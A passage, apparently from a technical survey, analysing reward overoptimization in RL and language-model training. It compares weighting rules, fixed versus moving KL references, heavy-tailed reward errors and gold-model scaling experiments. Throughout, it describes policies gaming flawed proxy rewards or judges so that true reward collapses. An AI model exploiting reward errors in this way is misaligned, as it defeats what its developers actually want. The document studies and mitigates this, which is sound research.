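CEM's true reward of 2.70 is well above the best reached by reward-weighted regression (2.13) or exponential weights (1.86). CEM does better because it drops A and B at once and gives C the same weight as D within the elite set, although D's score is twice as high. It is no better at limiting D's growth, since D's probability still rises tenfold. In the second round, D alone fills the top 10%, and the true reward falls to zero.

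A larger elite set slows this down. Keeping the top half doubles D's probability each round. The true reward then peaks at 2.76 in round 3, when D has a probability of 0.08, and reaches zero in round 7. With exact averages and discrete actions, repeated rounds select a smaller part of the original samples, so three rounds at 50% give the same policy as one round at 12.5%. Five rounds at 10%, a common setting for planners, select the top 0.001%. A bell curve can't follow this selection exactly, but it is pushed in the same direction.

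With the rescaling described above, MPPI's exponential weights concentrate on D even sooner. The proxy rewards in the example run from 1 to 6, so a rescaled temperature of 0.1 corresponds to η = 0.5. At that temperature, one round puts almost all the probability on D, as shown earlier.

With a finite batch, the outcome of CEM depends on whether the batch includes D. If a batch of 100 draws misses it, the elite set almost always consists only of C, and the policy then stays at C, the best action. A batch of 1,000 draws misses D with a probability of only 0.00004, so the search will almost certainly find the error.

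## Limits measured from the last policy and from a fixed reference

Reward-weighted regression, REPS, MPO and planners that run repeated rounds limit how far each new policy can move from the previous round's policy, so the reference changes every round. Much language-model training instead uses a fixed reference, usually the model before reinforcement learning began. The two limits are the same in the first round, but after several rounds a moving reference allows policies that a fixed one rules out.

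### How small steps add up

Suppose the reward stays the same, and each round multiplies the last policy by exp(R/η) and renormalizes. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to

π₀(a) × exp(k R(a)/η),

where π₀ is the first policy. Smaller steps therefore slow the policy down, but it still ends up choosing only the actions with the highest proxy reward. *Local Search for Policy Iteration in Continuous Control* (2020) contrasts methods that trade reward against closeness to a reference with EM policy search, which can converge to the highest expected reward.

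The starting policy affects the final policy only if several actions tie for the best score. In that case, according to *Divergence-Regularized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2021), the tied actions share the probability in proportion to their starting probabilities. If C also had a proxy reward of 6 in the running example, the policy would end with C at 95% and D at 5%.

REPS recomputes η in every round, so the exponent becomes R times the sum of 1/η over the rounds. The table shows the results of repeating the exact REPS update on the running example with a budget of 0.1 nats per round. The second column gives the highest probability that any sequence of updates within this budget could assign to D.

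| Round | Maximum for D | D under REPS | KL from start under REPS (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0 | 1.73 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 8% | 5% | 0.10 | 2.17 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 23% | 16% | 0.45 | 2.77 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 43% | 33% | 1.09 | 3.52 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 65% | 54% | 2.00 | 4.36 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 85% | 75% | 3.05 | 5.14 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 98% | 92% | 4.03 | 5.74 | 0.22 |

By round 7, always choosing D is 0.08 nats from the last policy, which is within the budget. If the same budget were measured from the starting policy, the probability of D could never exceed 8%, and the solution would stay at its round 1 values.

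After six updates, each with a KL limit of 0.1 nats, the policy ends 4 nats from where it started, although the limits add up to only 0.6. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so k equal steps in the same direction produce about k² times the divergence of one step. A smaller limit on each update therefore restrains the total change less than it seems to. Three updates at 0.01 take the policy 0.097 nats from the start, almost as far as one update at 0.1.

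Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observed this growth in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained with PPO, which limits the change from a recent policy, and set the penalty for diverging from the initial policy to zero. That divergence then grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

### Noise averages out, reward errors do not

When the algorithm estimates the action-values anew in each round, the exponent contains the sum of all the estimates. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, describe the benefit as an implicit averaging of the Q-values. If the errors are independent from round to round, 100 rounds multiply the real differences between actions by 100 but the noise by only about 10. Persistent errors, such as an error in the proxy reward, grow as fast as the real differences.

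The averaging depends on a fixed penalty on the policy's change in each round. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (Lazić, Hao and colleagues, 2021) studied replacing that penalty with a hard limit, as in TRPO and MPO's E-step. In the paper's test, an agent chose between two actions with noisy rewards and updated its policy after every 20 trials. Under a hard limit, the policy moves as far as the limit allows, even when the estimated difference between the actions is only noise.

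If the true difference is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the wrong action looks better in at least 13% of rounds. With TRPO's limit set to 0.1, the better action has a probability of at most 90% after each such round. In the experiments, TRPO found the better action quickly but kept switching away from it, while the penalized version converged on every problem.

### What a fixed reference limits

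The usual objective with a fixed reference is to maximize

E_π[R] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is a single exponential tilt of the reference policy with temperature β. Once the policy reaches it, further training has no reason to move the policy any further.

In language-model training, R is the reward model's score for a complete answer. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the algorithm usually gives this score at the end of the answer but applies the penalty throughout, subtracting β(log π − log π_ref) at each token. For longer tasks, *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) subtracts the penalty from the reward at every step. It proves that alternating between evaluating and improving the policy converges to the best policy under this penalized reward if the action space is bounded.

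A fixed penalty is weaker protection than a fixed budget, because a high enough score can outweigh it. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that occasionally produces bad outputs, which an automated judge overrates. If 1% of the model's outputs are bad, they become the majority once the judge scores them more than 4.6 temperatures above the good ones. Reducing the share of bad outputs to 0.01% only raises this threshold to 9.2.

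A fixed budget limits the probability of D, but it also limits real improvement. Even with a perfect reward, no policy within 0.1 nats of the starting policy in the running example has an expected true reward above 2.03. The policy that always chooses C would give 3, but it is 1.66 nats away. With a perfect reward and a moving reference, the search would reach that policy.

The protection also depends on what the reference policy already does. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts before training. A budget of 0.1 nats on whole trajectories, measured from that policy, would let the rate rise to 32%.

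The same choice appears in training language models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, use one algorithm for both objectives. It optimizes the penalized reward if the reference stays fixed at the initial model, and the reward alone if the latest model replaces the reference in every round. The moving reference did better on problems like those in training, but they note that a stronger penalty towards the initial model is known to reduce overfitting and the forgetting of other tasks.

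In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of a fixed reference on grade-school mathematics problems. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models, either with a rule that checked the answer or with a language model as judge. The table gives their accuracy on test problems.

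| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty held the smaller model back and made little difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability without the penalty, even though the judge was given the correct answers. The researchers did not tune the penalty's strength for these tasks, so a weaker penalty might have done less harm. They report that some recent language-model projects have dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, while others have kept it for stability.

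### When early stopping does the same job

In a one-step problem with a fixed reward and exact updates, each round of exponential tilting with a moving reference gives a policy that also solves the fixed-reference problem for some penalty β. For example, stopping after five rounds at η = 10 gives exactly the policy that a fixed reference gives with β = 2. Stopping when the divergence from the starting policy reaches a budget likewise gives the same policy as imposing that budget with a fixed reference.

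Large steps can overshoot the best stopping point. The highest true reward on this path is 1.86, at 0.19 nats from the start. Four rounds with a limit of 0.01 nats each end at 0.18 nats and match that reward to within rounding, while rounds with a limit of 0.1 jump from 0.10 to 0.45 nats. The algorithm also has no access to the true reward, so someone still has to choose the budget in advance.

Reward-weighted regression instead multiplies the probabilities by R in each round. Since Rᵏ = exp(k log R), stopping after k rounds gives the fixed-reference solution for the logarithm of the reward, with temperature 1/k. The equivalence between early stopping and a fixed penalty also fails in tasks with several steps, because only the penalty lowers the value of states where the policy will later have to depart from the reference.

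With neural networks, the equivalence has to be tested empirically. Gao and colleagues compared training runs with different penalties, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. At a given divergence from the initial policy, the stand-in reward was the same whatever the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The penalty did increase the proxy reward at the same divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and true reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes from these results that stopping at a KL threshold is a form of KL regularization.

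The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by contrast, states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, though training may need more steps to reach that divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings, which may explain the disagreement.

Stopping early enough to be safe can sacrifice a lot of reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule for when to stop, based on how far the true reward might differ from the proxy, measured as an angle. The rule prevented overoptimization in every experiment but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the two rewards were close.

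### References that move occasionally

Some training runs periodically reset the reference to the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues show that if training converges before each reset, k periods with penalty β end at the same policy as one period with penalty β/k. Resetting should then be no safer than using a weaker penalty.

Their experiments contradict this. They trained four models to summarize Reddit posts, used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, and measured how often that reward model preferred the trained model's summary to a human-written one. Resets raised this rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a model with one billion parameters. Two other models also gained, and the fourth was almost unchanged, at 82.0% against 82.5%. For the one-billion-parameter model, no fixed penalty matched the resets, and weakening the penalty in stages closed only part of the gap. Their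 explanation is that long training between resets moves the model to regions where small changes in its parameters barely affect the score, and that the reward model is more accurate there.

Resets can also help when the desired behaviour is far from the starting point. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) trains language models to reason in other languages, resetting the reference and adding a KL penalty late in training. Removing both lowered performance substantially, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

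Another compromise is to flatten the last policy before using it as the reference. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026) studies this for linear systems with quadratic costs. With an ordinary moving reference, the random variation in the commands dies out, so the controller stops exploring. Flattening the reference keeps some variation permanently but raises the average cost.

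Raising the last policy's probabilities to a power α below 1 also stops the exponent from growing forever. With a fixed reward, the exponent levels off at R/((1 − α)η). But each round weakens the influence of the starting policy, so D's low starting probability eventually stops holding it down. With α = 0.9 and η = 20, the final temperature is 2 and D ends at 69%. With a fixed reference at the same temperature, D ends at 7%.

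### Planners

Divergence compounds in the same way over the rounds within one planning step. Five CEM rounds that each keep the top 10% can move up to 11.5 nats from the first distribution. In MPPI, five moves of one standard deviation in the same direction, at 0.5 nats each, put the plan 12.5 nats from where the search began, because the divergence between two Gaussians with the same spread grows with the square of the distance between their means.

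If the planner starts every search from the same fixed distribution, the count of rounds resets to zero at each time step, so the effect of a score error on the plan can build up only within a single search.

Most planners instead start from the previous plan. This reference is between a moving and a fixed one, because the mean carries over but the spread does not. With a horizon of 30 steps and one update per time step, an action enters at the end of the plan and is updated about 30 times before the robot carries it out. Replanning may correct a model error in that time, but if the proxy reward is wrong, every update can push the action in the same direction.

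## Which kinds of reward error each weighting rule amplifies

A divergence limit caps how far the policy can move, but the outputs it moves towards depend on how the reward error relates to the true reward and on how the method turns scores into weights.

### Independent and correlated errors

Suppose that, over the reference policy's outputs, the true reward and the reward error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations s and e respectively. The proxy reward is their sum, so its variance is s² + e².

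An exponential tilt of normal rewards leaves their spread unchanged and moves their means. At temperature η, the mean proxy reward rises by (s² + e²)/η and the mean true reward by s²/η. The KL divergence from the reference policy is (s² + e²)/(2η²). Setting this equal to a budget K and solving for η gives

true gain = s² √(2K) / √(s² + e²).

Without the error, the gain would be s√(2K). The error multiplies it by s/√(s² + e²), the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Independent error therefore makes the gain smaller for a given divergence budget, but not negative. At a fixed temperature it doesn't reduce the gain, because exp(proxy/η) is the product of exp(true/η) and exp(error/η), and the second factor is independent of the true reward. The same gain then requires more divergence.

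If the error and the true reward have covariance c, the gain becomes (s² + c)√(2K) / √(s² + e² + 2c). When c is below −s², the proxy and the true reward are negatively correlated, so the gain is negative and every step lowers the true reward. The table uses s = 1 and K = 2.

| Error | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Independent, standard deviation 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
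| Independent, standard deviation 3 | 6.32 | 0.63 |
| Standard deviation 2, correlation −0.75 with the true reward | 2.83 | −0.71 |

The second and fourth rows have the same proxy gain, so the proxy reward cannot reveal which case applies.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied a different procedure that keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. For normal rewards and a high threshold m, the average true reward is about m(s² + c)/(s² + e² + 2c), so its sign depends on the same covariance. Their proof assumes that the true reward varies more than the error, which rules out the harmful case because c then stays above −s². They also find that the correlation between proxy and true reward among the remaining outputs shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, even though the true reward keeps growing. A low correlation among the top-scoring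 outputs is therefore not by itself evidence of harm.

When rewards are normally distributed, exponential tilting leaves the covariance unchanged, so the true reward either keeps rising or falls from the start. In the running example, tilting reduces the covariance from 0.52 at the starting policy to zero where the true reward peaks.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any reward distribution, the gain in true reward equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the true reward and the normalized weight exp(proxy/η)/Z. Anyone with a stand-in for the true reward can therefore estimate the gain before training, using samples from the reference policy. In the paper's tests, this usually took fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, but more at low temperatures, where a few samples dominate the average.

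The proxy tilt multiplies each output's weight under the ideal tilt by exp(error/η). At η = 2, tilting the running example by the true reward gives D a probability of 0.4% and an expected true reward of 2.00. D's error of 6 multiplies its weight by 20, which raises its probability to 7.5% and lowers the expected true reward to 1.86. At η = 1, the factor is 403.

Averaging several reward models reduces the error, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with n models the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors average to zero for every output, so it doesn't apply if all the models score D too high, because their average is then too high as well.

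### The square-root bound

The square root in the Gaussian formula holds for every policy within the budget, not only for the exponential tilt. The proof reuses the lower bound from the EM derivation. For any policy q and any positive t,

t × E_q[R] − KL(q || p) ≤ log E_p[exp(tR)].

Let R be normal under p with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is then tμ + t²σ²/2. If the divergence is at most K, rearranging gives

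E_q[R] − μ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, so the tightest version uses the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, √(2K)/σ. The result is

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

Doubling the gain therefore takes at least four times the budget.

The proof uses normality only to evaluate the average of exp(tR), so it also works for sub-Gaussian rewards, for which that average is no larger than for a normal reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound for these rewards and extends it from the proxy to the true reward, with a loss that reflects the proxy's errors. For non-normal rewards, σ cannot simply be set to the standard deviation. The running example's true reward has a standard deviation of 0.79, which gives a ceiling of 2.02 at K = 0.1, but the best policy within that budget reaches 2.03.

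Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the optimal proxy gain is exactly η times the sum of KL(new || old) and KL(old || new). In the running example at η = 2, the two divergences are 0.16 and 0.13, so the gain is 2 × (0.16 + 0.13) = 0.58. For normal rewards, both divergences equal K and η equals σ/√(2K), so the formula reduces to the square-root law, σ√(2K). They describe their result as a refutation of square-root scaling, but the law fails only to the extent that rewards are not normal.

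A larger budget is of no use if the reward model knows too little to spend it well. Aouad and colleagues add a second ceiling that depends on the amount of preference data:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy has no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, it picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, whose expected maximum exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

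Aouad and colleagues' largest data set has 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. If each response suits only its own prompt, 2pM is 600, and a budget above log 601 = 6.4 nats cannot raise the ceiling on the gain. Ten times as much data would raise that ceiling by only 17%. The bound holds for any way of fitting the reward model, and noisy judgements do not change it. Aouad and colleagues also construct data sets and policies whose gain grows at the same rate as the bound.

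The model assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses that nobody compared. Real reward models generalize to new responses, and p represents this only crudely. The bound also limits only gains, so a policy that exceeds the useful budget may do harm.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. For such rewards the average of exp(tR) is infinite for every t > 0, so the proof above fails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the bound fails too. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

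The construction raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t, without changing the relative odds among outputs on the same side of the threshold. The expected score rises by roughly c or more, however large t is. The divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability increases. For a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t grows. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where the score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, with an exponential tail.

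| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL, tail 1/t³ | KL, tail exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the expected score rises by about 15 for the heavy tail and about 10 for the exponential tail. If the true reward is normal, the square-root bound still applies to it and limits its rise in the last row to 0.024 standard deviations. Nearly all of the rise in the score is then error, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

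The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence both keep growing, in which case the true reward may grow too. Under a fixed KL cap, they think a poor outcome is likely, because the policy can raise its proxy reward by making rare errors more extreme without increasing the divergence.

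Their positive result covers light-tailed errors. As the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit, provided that the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent and that the true reward has no upper limit. The factorization of the weights explains why. When the error is independent, tilting by the proxy has the same effect on the true reward as tilting by the true reward itself. Each premise matters:

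- **Light tails.** If the error is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(error/η) is infinite at every temperature, so the tilt does not exist.
- **An unbounded true reward.** If the true reward has a maximum, the policy approaches that maximum instead of growing forever, which is still a good outcome.
- **Independence.** Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal and the proxy is exact, except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1. There the proxy has a normal error with mean zero and variance 4. A very high score then almost always comes from a mediocre output with a large error, so the true reward stays bounded as selection tightens. The paper gives its limit as 0, but an output with a true reward near 1 needs the smallest error to pass a high threshold, so the limit is 1.

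The same division appears when the method keeps every sample above a reward threshold, as the cross-entropy method does. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average true reward of the kept samples returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential, as a normal one is, this average grows without limit. An exactly exponential tail falls between these cases, and the average levels off at 1 if the tail has the form exp(−t) and the true reward is standard normal.

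Heavy-tailed errors can do much more harm when they depend on the true reward. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the true reward is never negative, and outputs with a low true reward tend to have the largest errors. Raising the threshold then drives the true reward to zero instead of back to its average. The true reward falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Raising the threshold tenfold cuts it to a hundredth of its previous value if the error exceeds t with probability proportional to 1/t², and to a tenth if that probability is proportional to 1/t.

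Kwa and colleagues tested whether a real reward model has heavy-tailed errors by scoring 16,000 texts by the language model Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked roughly normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They did not search every sequence, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Gao and colleagues still found overoptimization in language models, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the true reward.

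One possible remedy, proposed by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, is to use the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence that limits reward-weighted regression. In the heavy-tailed table, the move at t = 1,000 has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. At t = 1,000,000 the KL divergence falls almost to zero, while the chi-squared divergence rises to 100 million.

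Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 bounds the proxy gain for a family of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones. At order 2, the best policy weights each output by how far its score exceeds a cutoff, which is reward-weighted regression with the cutoff as its zero point. Ordinary reward-weighted regression has no fixed limit, because an extreme score widens its trust region. The proofs bound only the proxy reward, so the remaining gain may still come from reward error.

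### Proportional, exponential and rank-based weights

The methods described so far use proportional weights (the original reward-weighted regression), exponential weights (REPS, MPO and MPPI) or only the ranking (the cross-entropy method). Best-of-n, a common way to choose among a language model's answers, also uses only the ranking. It draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

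Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, 2025) cite a tighter limit of log n − 1 + 1/n. For n = 10, the tighter limit is 1.4 nats, compared with a divergence of 2.3 for the cross-entropy method with a 10% elite set. On a summarization task and a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest proxy reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO fell well short.

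One inequality limits the damage under all three rules. Let ε be the root-mean-square reward error under the reference policy. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average error under the reweighted policy is at most ε√(1 + χ²), a term in the regret bound of Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*. Since 1/(1 + χ²) is the effective share of a large batch, weights that leave only 1% effective can amplify the error tenfold. In the running example, ε is 0.6:

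| Weights | Largest possible average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, one round | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Exponential, η = 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Exponential, η = 1 | 2.18 | 2.12 |
| Top 10% | 1.90 | 0.60 |

The average error is largest when the weights are proportional to the error. Exponential weights at η = 1 come close to this because D gets nearly all of the weight in both cases.

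If D's score were 60 instead of 6, proportional weights would raise its probability to 26% in one round. Exponential weights at a fixed η = 2 would raise it above 99.9%, while REPS with a budget of 0.1 would limit it to 8%. The ranking would stay the same, so best-of-10 would still give D a probability of 9.6%, and a 10% elite set would still give it 10%.

Rank-based rules therefore resist large errors but are vulnerable to small ones. For example, a second proxy scores B, C and D correctly, with D at 0, but scores A at 3.1 instead of 1. This places A, the starting policy's most common action, just above C. The table shows the true reward under each rule, from a starting value of 1.67.

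| Weights | First proxy (rare D scores 6) | Second proxy (common A scores 3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, one round | 1.97 | 1.64 |
| Proportional, five rounds | 1.18 | 1.51 |
| Exponential, η = 2 | 1.86 | 1.62 |
| Exponential, η = 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Top 10%, one round | 2.70 | 1.00 |

The cross-entropy method, the best rule on the first proxy, ties for worst on the second. Its elite set contains only A, because A makes up half of all samples. Proportional and exponential weights depend on the size of A's lead over C, which is only 0.1, so they barely favour A over C. They still lose a little true reward, because the second proxy has a slightly negative covariance with the true reward (−0.08). As in the last row of the Gaussian table, true reward falls from the first step.

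Distance explains part of the difference. Always choosing A is only log 2 = 0.69 nats from the starting policy, whereas always choosing D is 4.61 nats away. A policy that maximizes the second proxy within any KL budget above 0.69 nats would also end at A, so a KL budget is a weak defence against errors on common outputs. When the two rules move the same short distance, their ranking reverses. At about 0.1 nats, keeping the top 90% gives a true reward of 1.66 and an exponential tilt gives 1.57. In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) showed by exact computation on eight outputs that, at the same temperature and reward range, the tilt moved the policy much further when the high rewards were on rare outputs than when they were on common ones.

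Soft best-of-n is a compromise between the rules. It draws one of the n answers at random with exponential weights instead of always taking the top one, so the size of the lead still has some effect. Aminian and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments, that it helps most when the proxy is poor. Phan and colleagues prove that the resulting policy never moves further from the reference than the exact tilt at the same temperature, so a finite batch also limits how far the policy can move.

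Hsu and colleagues recommend choosing the rule separately for each prompt, favouring exponential weights when high scores are rare and linear weights when many answers score close to the maximum. (They call the second case heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues use that term differently.) They reason that rare high scores may be outstanding answers. However, their bound summarizes the reward error by its average size, and D is a rare high score that is wrong. The distribution of scores alone is not enough to tell D from an outstanding answer.

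### More selection and the true reward

As n grows, best-of-n tends to select samples that the proxy ranks higher. Under the first proxy, the true reward rises to 2.60 at n = 10, then falls to 1.10 at n = 100 as D becomes likely to appear among the draws. Under the second proxy, the true reward falls immediately, to 1.40 at n = 2 and 1.12 at n = 4. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible patterns for the true reward: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and a steady fall.

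Khalaf and colleagues' theorem states that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. This holds if the true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking, but not in general. Take four outputs with probabilities 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, in ascending order of proxy reward, and true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. Best-of-n then has an expected true reward of 0.09 at n = 1, 0.72 at n = 20, 0.31 at n = 300 and 0.99 at n = 5,000. Their algorithm for finding the best n relies on there being a single peak, and a search that stops at the first peak could miss a better one.

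Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reached a similar conclusion with an exact calculation on five outputs. Their starting probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, so the average true reward starts at 0.31. With a proxy that overrates the two rarest outputs, exponential tilting raises this average to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 at the lowest temperature tested. Best-of-n raises it to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. With a proxy that gives the most common output a score of 0.9, although its true reward is 0, both methods lower the average as they shift probability towards that output.

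Proportional weights on Wahi's first proxy peak at 0.70 after four rounds, slightly above the other two weighting rules, whereas best-of-n was well ahead in the running example. The results differ because of the size of the errors. Wahi's proxy overrates the rarest output by 0.9 but scores it only 0.2 above the best one, so weights that respond to size favor it only slightly.

Wahi also tested a restricted method that can shift probability in only one direction along a fixed feature, as a stand-in for editing a prompt. It ended at a true reward of 0.60 with the first proxy, because it could not concentrate on the rarest output, but at 0.04 with the second. A restriction protects against a reward error only if it keeps the policy away from the outputs where the error occurs.

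### The five methods compared

The table's entries for reward-weighted regression are for raw, positive returns. With exponential weights at a fixed temperature, the method responds to outliers, rescaling and luck as MPPI does. The last column applies when the limit in each round is measured from the latest policy, not from a fixed reference.

| Method | Weight | Effect of a huge outlier | Effect of multiplying rewards by ten | Bias towards luck | Limit per update | Limit overall |
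|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | Proportional to the return | Weight grows in proportion to the score | None | None | Chi-squared divergence, with a radius set by the spread of values | None |
| REPS | exp(Bellman error/η), with η computed from the budget | η rises, so the outlier's probability stays within the budget | None | Yes, when each action has a single observed outcome | KL(new \|\| old), on the weighted samples | None |
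| MPO | exp(Q/η), with η computed from the budget | η rises for all states, but the affected state can exceed the average limit | None | None if Q is accurate | Average KL(new \|\| old) for the weights and KL(old \|\| new) for the policy | None |
| MPPI | exp(−cost/η), with η usually set by hand | Can take nearly all the weight | Same as dividing η by ten | Yes | None on the weights, but the new plan is an average of the sampled plans | None, as each search starts from the last plan |
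| Cross-entropy method | Equal for the elite set, zero for the rest | Same weight as any other elite sample | None | Yes, for gambles that can beat the threshold | log(1/elite fraction), or 2.3 nats at 10%, before the fit | None |

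## Experiments on over-optimized rewards and models

The running example gives the true reward of every action. An experiment on a language model also needs a true reward, but paying people to judge answers at every stage of training would cost too much. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and defined its scores as the true reward.

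### Gold models and the first curves

Their experiment had four steps:

1. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The answer with the higher gold score always won.
2. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned to predict the winners.
3. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters raised its proxy reward, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with PPO.
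4. The gold model scored the resulting answers, and Gao and colleagues plotted its scores against the KL divergence from the initial policy.

With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. The term αd is the square-root law, and the other term is the loss from overoptimization. By these formulas, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and declines more slowly, returning to its starting value at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably does not hold for very small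 d.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats, and its predictions were accurate.

At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning had improved and overoptimized less than best-of-n. Best-of-n only chooses among the initial policy's answers, so its divergence grows roughly with log n, whereas PPO's grows with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also drift in ways that increase the divergence but affect neither reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak gold reward. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

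Larger proxies gave better curves, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxies would slow the rise of the gold reward but not make it fall. The gold reward did fall, so Gao and colleagues inferred that their proxies also had errors of another kind.

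The same curve appears in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, as the true reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Part of the problem was answer length, which models with little capacity or a small KL budget relied on most. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

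### The value of more preference data

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons but found no simple law for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies barely beat chance.

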